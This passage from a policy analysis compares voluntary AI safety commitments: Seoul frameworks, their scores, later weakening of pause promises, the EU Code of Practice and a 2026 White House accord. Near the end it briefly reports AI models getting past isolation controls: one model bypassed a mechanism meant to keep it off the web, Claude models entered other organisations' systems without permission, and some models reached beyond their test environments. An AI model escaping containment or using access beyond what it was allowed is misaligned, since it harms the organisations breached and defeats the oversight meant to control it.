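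Two of those six, Mistral AI and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no framework in June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index is a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It doesn't cover the others, so any of them could have published a framework since December.

The deadline probably had some effect. Seven of the original sixteen signatories published their first framework between signing and about the time of the summit: Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, G42, Naver and xAI. These frameworks are better evidence of depth in practice than most of the White House scores, because the companies had no such document before they made the promise. They might still have written them for other reasons, such as expected regulation. From April through December 2025, no other signatory published a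 first framework, and those that had missed the deadline faced no penalty.

Six of the first seven companies published a framework, compared with six of the thirteen newcomers, so including the newcomers lowers the overall rate from 86 to 60 percent.

A company's country predicts whether it published a framework about as well as its joining date does. Nine of the eleven American signatories published one, compared with three of the nine from other countries. The thirteen companies outside the first seven include four American ones, of which xAI, Magic and Nvidia published a framework and IBM did not. None of the three Chinese signatories published one. The wider range of countries may therefore have lowered the publication rate more than the larger number of companies did.

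A company that hasn't published a framework may still take precautions. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies only by the Western habit of publishing voluntary policies. The reviewers credited Zhipu with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents, but criticised it for leaving the most serious risks to government guidance. Zhipu had still promised to publish a framework, and hadn't done so two years later.

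### What the frameworks contain

Some of the twelve published frameworks are far more complete than others. In December 2025, METR recorded which of nine common elements each one contained. The elements include security for model weights, conditions for halting work, and capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model too dangerous without new protections. METR counted an element as present even if its wording was weak.

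*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the same twelve companies in more detail. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, and they based their 65 criteria on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, decides how much risk is acceptable, reduces risk and organises its decisions. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed the scores.

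The Future of Life Institute gave letter grades to nine companies, including seven Seoul signatories. Members of a panel of seven experts reviewed the evidence and graded the companies, and the institute averaged their grades. The panel did its own grading of safety frameworks, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI supplied, so its assessment is not fully independent of SaferAI's.

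| Company | When it joined | METR elements, out of nine | Stelling and colleagues' score | Future of Life Institute grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First seven | 9 | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | First seven | 9 | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | First seven | 9 | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | First seven | 9 | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | First seven | 9 | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | First seven | 8 | 18% | Not graded |
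| Cohere | Second White House round | 4 | 8% | Not graded |
| G42 | New at Seoul | 9 | 24% | Not graded |
| xAI | New at Seoul | 6 | 16% | D |
| Naver | New at Seoul | 5 | 10% | Not graded |
| Zhipu | New at Seoul | No framework | No framework | D- |
| Mistral AI | New at Seoul | No framework | No framework | F |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | 5 | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | February 2025 | 7 | 11% | Not graded |

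The newcomers' frameworks are weaker on average. Stelling and colleagues' scores average 24 percent for the six companies from the first seven and about 14 percent for the other six. The gap is similar in METR's count, where the first group averages 8.8 elements and the second averages 6. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern for the White House commitments, with earlier signatories generally scoring higher.

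Low scores are common in both groups, though, and the highest is 34 percent. Stelling and colleagues set an aspirational standard and don't expect a young industry to meet all of it. They calculated that a company adopting the best practices already found across the frameworks would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from leaving out practices that some competitor has already put in writing.

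G42, an Emirati company that was new at Seoul, scored higher than four of the original signatories: Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. G42 scored 90 percent for its management risk committee and for its commitment to annual outside audits, which most of the others lacked. These may be real strengths, but a company has an advantage when its future graders help draft its framework. METR gave G42 credit for all nine elements, which is evidence that its framework is unusually complete, but not that it is better than Google DeepMind's.

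Other newcomers also outscored some original signatories in particular areas. Nvidia scored 23 percent for how it organises its decisions, Naver 18 and xAI 16, compared with 15 for Meta and 12 for Google DeepMind. Naver also matched OpenAI's 90 percent for board oversight. Late signing therefore doesn't always produce a weaker document. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies behind the frontier publish strong frameworks because ambitious promises are easier to make when a company is less likely to have to carry them out.

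None of the newcomers graded by the Future of Life Institute outranked an original signatory. The institute's index also graded two companies that never signed at Seoul, DeepSeek and Alibaba. For frameworks, Alibaba received the same D- as Zhipu, and DeepSeek the same F as Mistral AI. Four companies allow only a rough comparison, but signing without publishing seems to have made little difference to the grades.

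### Promises missing from the documents

Some companies published frameworks without the thresholds or the promise to stop described in the Seoul text. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. They could be managing risk in another way, but a reader can't easily tell which results would make them stop.

Only six of the twenty signatories published frameworks with conditions for halting both development and deployment, the two parts of their promise to stop: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Amazon, Naver and xAI describe when they would halt deployment but not development, while Magic and Nvidia do the reverse. Cohere describes neither.

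Cohere also covers different risks from most of the others. Its framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and discriminatory results. It excludes radiological and nuclear threats and self-replicating models because Cohere considers research into their likelihood methodologically immature. These choices may suit a company that sells language models to businesses. They also show that the Seoul text allowed a signatory to publish a framework that barely addressed the risks its competitors considered most serious.

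A strong framework also may not predict how a company behaves. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies promised, and they give xAI as an example of a company that didn't follow through. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's abilities and safety tests.

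In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, it had not published details of the model's safety testing. Google replied that it was meeting the commitments and that the model had gone through safety checks, including some by outside testers.

Both sides could cite the Seoul text, which includes a commitment to public reporting but sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model. The White House commitments are clearer on this point because companies promised a report for each significant new release. Without that detail in the Seoul text, people who disagreed about whether Google had complied were also disagreeing about what compliance required.

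### Revisions with and without reasons

Revising a framework doesn't necessarily weaken it, since a company may learn that a threshold measures the wrong thing. But Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of the xAI and Google DeepMind frameworks and found changes that made both less specific, without clear justification.

xAI's draft of February 2025 promised outside testing of its safeguards. The final version, published in August, says only that xAI may give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. The draft also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, while the final version says that xAI may do so. xAI removed some specific capability thresholds as well. Grok 4, which it had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. METR still counts the final framework as containing thresholds of some kind,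 and Stelling and colleagues don't establish that xAI changed them because of Grok 4. The timing nevertheless makes it hard to rule out.

Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework:

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold gives an example: doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress | Threshold refers only to substantial acceleration over historical rates |
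| Updating the argument that a model is safe | Google DeepMind will update it after further testing | Google DeepMind may update it if necessary |
| Who oversees decisions | Names three internal councils | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
| Competitors | No provision for comparing risk with theirs | A small added risk compared with competitors can help justify deployment |

Version 3.0 also added coverage of manipulation, misaligned models and internal use, according to the Future of Life Institute. The framework covers more kinds of risk but gives outsiders less information about when Google DeepMind would act, so judging it simply stronger or weaker would hide one of these changes.

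xAI was a newcomer at Seoul and Google an original White House signatory, so vaguer wording wasn't confined to later arrivals. Google's change also can't be a composition effect, because it happened within one company.

### Safety levels tied to competitors

Several companies now make their precautions depend partly on what other developers do, though in different ways. The new provision about competitors is one example.

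Some signatories define danger relative to what is already available, on the reasoning that a model adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Google DeepMind assesses certain capabilities against widely available models. Meta's highest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

Suppose a hypothetical Firm A won't release a model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon unless other widely available models already can. Firm B, which has signed nothing, then releases such a model without safeguards. Firm A can now release its own, although neither its framework nor the list of signatories has changed. Firm C can do the same if it uses the same rule. Each release may add only a little risk, but the companies end up far below the standard they started with. The dangerous capability may also become harder to withdraw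 because several companies now supply it.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, has a different kind of clause, which lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the danger for everyone and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. The conditions include confirming that the release has happened, publicly acknowledging the change and judging that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

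That last condition prevents OpenAI from matching a careless rival, but the required level could still fall considerably. OpenAI also makes the judgements itself. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute described the clause as a rollback that lets OpenAI adjust requirements according to competitors' behaviour.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic had a similar escape clause before 2026. In version 2.2 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it said it might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, arguing that the additional risk from its own models would then be small. It still promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place.

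Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic went from committing to pause unilaterally to committing to "consider" pausing, depending on competitors.

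The case for the change is that a company that pauses alone may lose ground without making the world much safer, because less careful developers would continue. Stelling and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic and several of its competitors, warned in 2025 that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if others went ahead with weaker safeguards. The Forum's members have an interest in that conclusion, but it isn't unreasonable. In models of AI races, too, restraint by one developer achieves less when its rivals keep going.

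Anthropic also explained its change at length. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, and cite it as evidence that companies can revise their frameworks openly. Even after the change, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged Anthropic's policy the most detailed of the frameworks they graded and credited it with outside reviews of the company's risk reports. They gave it a B-, the highest grade for any framework.

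The same reviewers strongly criticised the new position on pausing. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The concern is that each company now has a reason to wait for the others and can use any lapse by one of them as an excuse. A promise that applies only when Anthropic is well ahead may also fail when it matters most, because companies have the strongest incentive to cut corners in a close race.

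It is debatable whether the new policy is compatible with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic published its changes and its reasons, as the Seoul text requires. But the Seoul promise to stop when risks exceed a company's thresholds includes no exception for a close competitor. Anthropic could avoid a contradiction by defining the threshold as the risk its model adds to what competitors have already created, but this would make the promise much weaker while still following its wording.

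### Weaker promises without new signatories

The Future of Life Institute reported that by June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. All four were among the first seven White House signatories. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says the finding suggests that voluntary safety rules had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

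The finding depends partly on judgement. In December 2025, METR still counted conditions for halting development and deployment in all four companies' frameworks. It used the earlier version of Anthropic's policy, and its count doesn't distinguish firm promises from conditional ones. It was already using version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, so the disagreement there is more about how to read the framework than about later changes.

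New signatories probably did not cause these changes. The UK government last added companies to the Seoul list in February 2025, a year before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main competitors, had been on both lists from the start. xAI first signed at Seoul, but it would have been a competitor anyway. The clauses also refer to what other developers build and release, not to who has signed.

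The earliest signatories' commitments can therefore lose depth while the list stays the same. This was possible because each company set its own terms and could loosen them without asking the others to agree to a softer text. The shared Seoul text hasn't changed, so this differs from a weakening of the shared terms. It also differs from a composition effect, because the companies whose promises became weaker are the ones that had scored best.

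Competition may even make a longer list useful. In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all three wanted other well-resourced companies, including in China, to stop at the same time under the same terms, which outsiders could verify. On that view, the leading companies would accept a demanding promise only if enough of their competitors did too. Their proposals didn't settle what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

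## Later lists: fewer signatories, partial signatures and refusals

Since Seoul, governments and industry bodies have produced several more lists. Many of the same companies had to decide again whether to sign, on terms that differed in subject, detail and legal force.

### A European code with a law behind it

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document those models and respect copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks. The Act states these duties broadly, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice explaining how to meet them. The European Commission published the code in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it complies with the Act. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15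 million, whichever is higher.

The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, as under the Seoul commitments, each company agrees to write a framework, define levels of risk and hold back a model whose risks it can't make acceptable. Each company still decides what is acceptable, but every signatory has to examine four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories also have to send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, report serious incidents within set periods and, in most cases, have outsiders evaluate the model.

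The Commission's list of August 2025 had about two dozen names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. It was longer than the Seoul list, and the text was more demanding. The count is misleading, though, because on severe risks the code binds only a handful of large developers. Its safety chapter applies only to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Many signatories are small European firms that build nothing near that size and could accept the chapter without having to do anything.

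Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. If he was right that it went beyond the Act, signing would have committed Meta to more than the law required. The refusal shows that the drafters didn't soften the final text enough to get every large developer to sign, although they may have softened earlier drafts for companies that did.

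Meta had less leverage here than it would have had over a purely voluntary text, because it had to comply with the Act whether or not it signed the code. Not signing changed how it had to prove its compliance.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It objected to other parts of the code as harmful to innovation, particularly the copyright rules, and has to show in another way that it meets the Act's duties on those subjects.

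Signing by chapter gives drafters an alternative to weakening a text. If a company would accept strict safety rules but not strict copyright rules, and it must sign the whole code or none of it, the drafters have to relax the copyright rules for everyone or lose the company. If it can sign only the safety chapter, they get its promise on safety and keep everyone else's promise on copyright. The result looks like one of Gilligan's treaties, in which members accept different levels, except that xAI chose its own combination and conceded nothing in exchange.

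If companies can sign only part of the code, they will tend to pick the chapters that require least of them, so a partial signature may commit them to little. The Commission also loses some leverage, because a company no longer has to accept the copyright chapter to use the code's simpler route to compliance on safety. Signatories also have to be counted separately for each chapter, since xAI has signed the safety chapter, which covers severe risk, but not the copyright chapter.

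### Two lists that leave severe risk aside

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which has close ties to the government. They included DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed at Seoul, and Zhipu, which did. The companies promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, disclose more about their models and support safety research. These promises overlap more with the White House commitments than with Seoul's. The commitments don't require companies to set thresholds for severe risks or to stop if a model crosses them.

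The Chinese list therefore included developers missing from the Seoul list, but its commitments on the most serious dangers were less demanding. It is especially hard to judge how much those commitments change what the companies do, because the companies must also follow binding Chinese rules on generative AI services.

In the New Delhi commitments of February 2026, made at the summit after Paris, international developers and Indian ones such as Sarvam voluntarily promised to share anonymised findings about how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and cultural settings. Neither promise deals with severe risk, whereas the Seoul commitments of 2024 included a promise to stop. The Indian hosts had made development and access their priorities, which is enough to explain the change of subject without considering the number of signatories, though it might look like a broad group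 settling for less. The new promises didn't cancel the Seoul ones.

### Six signatures at the White House

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the shortest list of signatories. President Donald Trump and six executives signed it on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times lists five chief executives: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). The sixth executive was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Trump directed federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

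Zuckerberg, one of the signatories, wrote the first draft. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Semafor and Politico, reports that the idea arose at a state dinner the week before, when Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support among the other guests. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it.

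Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD attended the lunch but didn't sign. The two Palantir executives there didn't sign either. Apple had nobody at the lunch, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*.

Microsoft didn't sign the accord, but it has accepted outside scrutiny elsewhere. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reported that the three companies agreed earlier in the year to give the US government early versions of their models for testing before release. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, later said there was "no path forward without regulation". Microsoft and Amazon also signed the European code, which asks for far more than the accord. Meta refused to sign that code and then drafted the accord. A company's willingness to sign evidently depends on the text and on who wrote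 it, so the voting models simplify a good deal by ranking companies from most to least cooperative.

All six companies were already on the Seoul list and had published safety frameworks. On the scale that Stelling and colleagues used in 2025, their frameworks average 23 percent, compared with 19 percent for all twelve published ones. The composition effect raises the average here, because the shorter list leaves out companies whose frameworks score lower on average.

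The list is also entirely American. The US government was pursuing China's cooperation separately, through a government channel for reporting serious AI incidents. That channel was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The same article calls Huang the former chief executive of Nvidia, so one of the six people who signed had left his post within seven weeks. Nvidia still attended a signatories' meeting in December, which suggests that both sides treated the promise as the company's.

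### Four layers of control

The accord fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its main terms, which ask each company for four "layers":

- **Internal controls** that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
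- **An internal team** that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that assesses the controls separately.
- **An independent committee of the board** that oversees the work and receives reports from the teams and auditors.

None of the accord's four layers includes a risk threshold, a request that companies set one, or a promise to stop developing or deploying a model. The Seoul commitments went further on both thresholds and promises, since companies had to name an intolerable level of risk and promise not to exceed it. Companies also had to publish a framework under Seoul, while the accord has no such requirement and its layers send information to the board, not to the public.

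All six companies in the accord promised to work with an external auditor, while Seoul signatories only had to consider outside evaluations where appropriate. Most of the company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined in 2025 lacked a commitment to annual outside audits, so the auditor promise may require a real change from some of the six. The accord's controls also apply during training, while Seoul let companies decide whether to assess risks that early.

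The signatories share an audit requirement, but what it achieves depends on the standard, which each company largely sets for itself. Under the accord, the auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company designs its controls to raise an alarm only when a model can help an expert build a new biological weapon. A model that helps novices make a known one wouldn't trigger the alarm, and an honest auditor could still report that the controls worked as intended.

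The signatories did agree to meet regularly to write shared standards, which could fill this gap. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that work on such standards had already begun elsewhere. The start-up AIUC had released a framework for AI safety audits the year before, with input from several prominent AI companies.

Deutscher also writes that the six companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices, including controls like those in the first layer. The accord has little depth for those practices, because the companies would have followed them anyway. But the controls didn't always prevent harm. OpenAI disclosed that the model behind the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. This is some argument for the other three layers, which are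 meant to find controls that fail.

No law backs the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The text says only that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. The accord had no penalties or deadlines when the executives signed it.

### The dates set in December

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration set up an AI task force to work with the companies, and that its charter was adopted in October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. On 3 December 2026 its members met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX is listed instead of xAI because xAI had become part of SpaceX. A Reuters report carried by CNA quotes the White House's account of what the companies agreed.

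| Layer | What the companies agreed in December | Date | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting controls in place | 31 December 2026 | Which "critical areas" the controls must cover |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards | 31 January 2027 | How strict the minimum is |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 | Its size and powers |
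| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 | When the first audit ends and who sees the results |
| Board committee | "Aim" to have it meet and review compliance with the accord | 31 January 2027 | What follows if it finds a breach |

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that these were the accord's first firm dates. The companies still face no penalty for missing them. A deadline adds depth on paper, and outsiders can check most of these dates if the companies announce what they have done. But each date marks the start of a task, so a company can hire an auditor in December and learn nothing from the audit for a year.

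The first layer may even have become vaguer. The September text gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of what the controls should monitor. In December the White House spoke of "critical areas", and the signatories had not agreed on a full definition, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report based partly on Semafor. They might still agree on a longer and more precise list than September's. Until they do, companies have to build controls without knowing exactly what those controls should monitor.

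The Seoul deadline had no penalty either, and several signatories missed it. The accord's six companies are more likely to meet their dates because they all already have safety staff and published frameworks. Meeting the dates would therefore be little evidence of the accord's depth.

### A small start, or a response to pressure

The accord, which Zuckerberg described to reporters as "a start", fits part of Downs and colleagues' advice to start small and admit others later. It began with six companies, which accepted more specific duties nine weeks later without adding anyone.

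The choice of members fits the advice less well. A founder following it would have begun with the companies most willing to restrain themselves, and the available scores don't show that these six were. Microsoft and Amazon scored at least as high as Meta, and well above Nvidia, on the White House commitments. METR also found more of its common elements in Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks than in xAI's and Nvidia's. These scores measure published documents, so they are only a rough guide to willingness, but they give no reason to think that the accord left out the least willing companies.

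Zuckerberg also said he wanted an accord "that the whole industry could come to", which differs from starting with strict terms and making others wait until they can accept them. A text written to attract the whole industry may be mild from the start, even with six signatories.

The events of 2026 better explain the timing and some of the wording. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links the clause on unintended access to disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. The companies promised to prevent such unintended access about three weeks after Anthropic disclosed the fourth case.

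Government attention had been growing too. In June, Trump issued an order on reviewing frontier models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each welcomed as an important step, according to Fortune (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House met leading AI companies in August to try to end confusion over how it would regulate such models. Amodei published a call for more oversight on 12 September, and other industry leaders supported it. After the signing, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said Congress would eventually have to legislate on AI safety.

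The companies may have signed partly to make legislation seem less urgent. But President Trump, who presided over the accord, was unlikely to replace it with a law, since he had resisted new safety rules and said that AI firms should police themselves. Pressure from Congress, customers and the companies' own staff may have mattered more.

At least one signatory thought the accord was not enough. On 30 November, three days before the task force set its dates, Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators based inside AI companies. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and said the government could have the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model. In his view, only a legal mandate could make every company comply. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted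 Axios article, there were no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after his first appeal.

Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, which the accord did not require. Anyone who later measures what the signatories did after September 2026 will have to separate such decisions from the effects of the accord, or they will credit the accord with restraint that companies chose for other reasons.

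David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to regulate. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that build many small custom models cannot. Sacks was criticizing Amodei's proposal for a law, but the accord's auditor and board committee are also largely fixed costs. A small developer might stay off the list because it can't afford the staff, even if it has no objection to the safety measures. Safety advocates reply that small models also carry risks, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

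If Microsoft and Amazon joined the accord on the December terms and the signatories kept them, its growth would start to resemble the sequence that Downs and colleagues recommended. If the signatories made the auditor optional to bring in smaller developers, that would be a clear case of weakened terms, because there would be two texts to compare and an identifiable cause.

### Breadth against depth on paper

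The table sets the later lists beside the Seoul commitments.

| List | Breadth | Severe risk | Thresholds and stopping | Outside checking | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Sixteen firms in six countries, later twenty | Main subject | Self-set thresholds and a promise to stop | Companies consider it | None |
| Chinese commitments, December 2024 | Seventeen Chinese firms | Not the focus | None | No required audit | None of its own |
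| EU Code, July 2025 | About two dozen firms, few of them subject to the safety chapter | Four named risks | Self-set risk levels; no going ahead if risks are unacceptable | Outside evaluation in most cases; reports to the AI Office | The AI Act applies whether or not a firm signs |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | International and Indian developers | Not covered | None | None | None |
| 2026 accord | Six American firms | Three named areas, plus unintended access to systems | None | External auditor for every firm | None |

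In these lists, the number of signatories isn't consistently related to how demanding the commitments are. The code has the most signatories and the most demanding text. The accord has the fewest signatories, and it is stricter than the Seoul commitments on audits but weaker on thresholds. The Chinese commitments have about as many signatories as Seoul's original list but are less demanding on severe risk.

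Five cases can't support much more than that. The lists had different hosts and subjects, and only the code interprets a binding law, which could explain its depth regardless of the number of signatories. The cases also aren't independent. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed at Seoul, accepted the code and joined the accord. Each time, they had already made earlier promises, which a drafter could leave out of the new text.

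How the lists rank by length depends on which signatories are counted. With all of them included, the EU Code has the longest list and the deepest commitments, which seems to contradict the trade-off. But its list is one of the shortest if only developers whose models fall under its safety chapter are counted, and the Code then looks like evidence that small groups agree to more.
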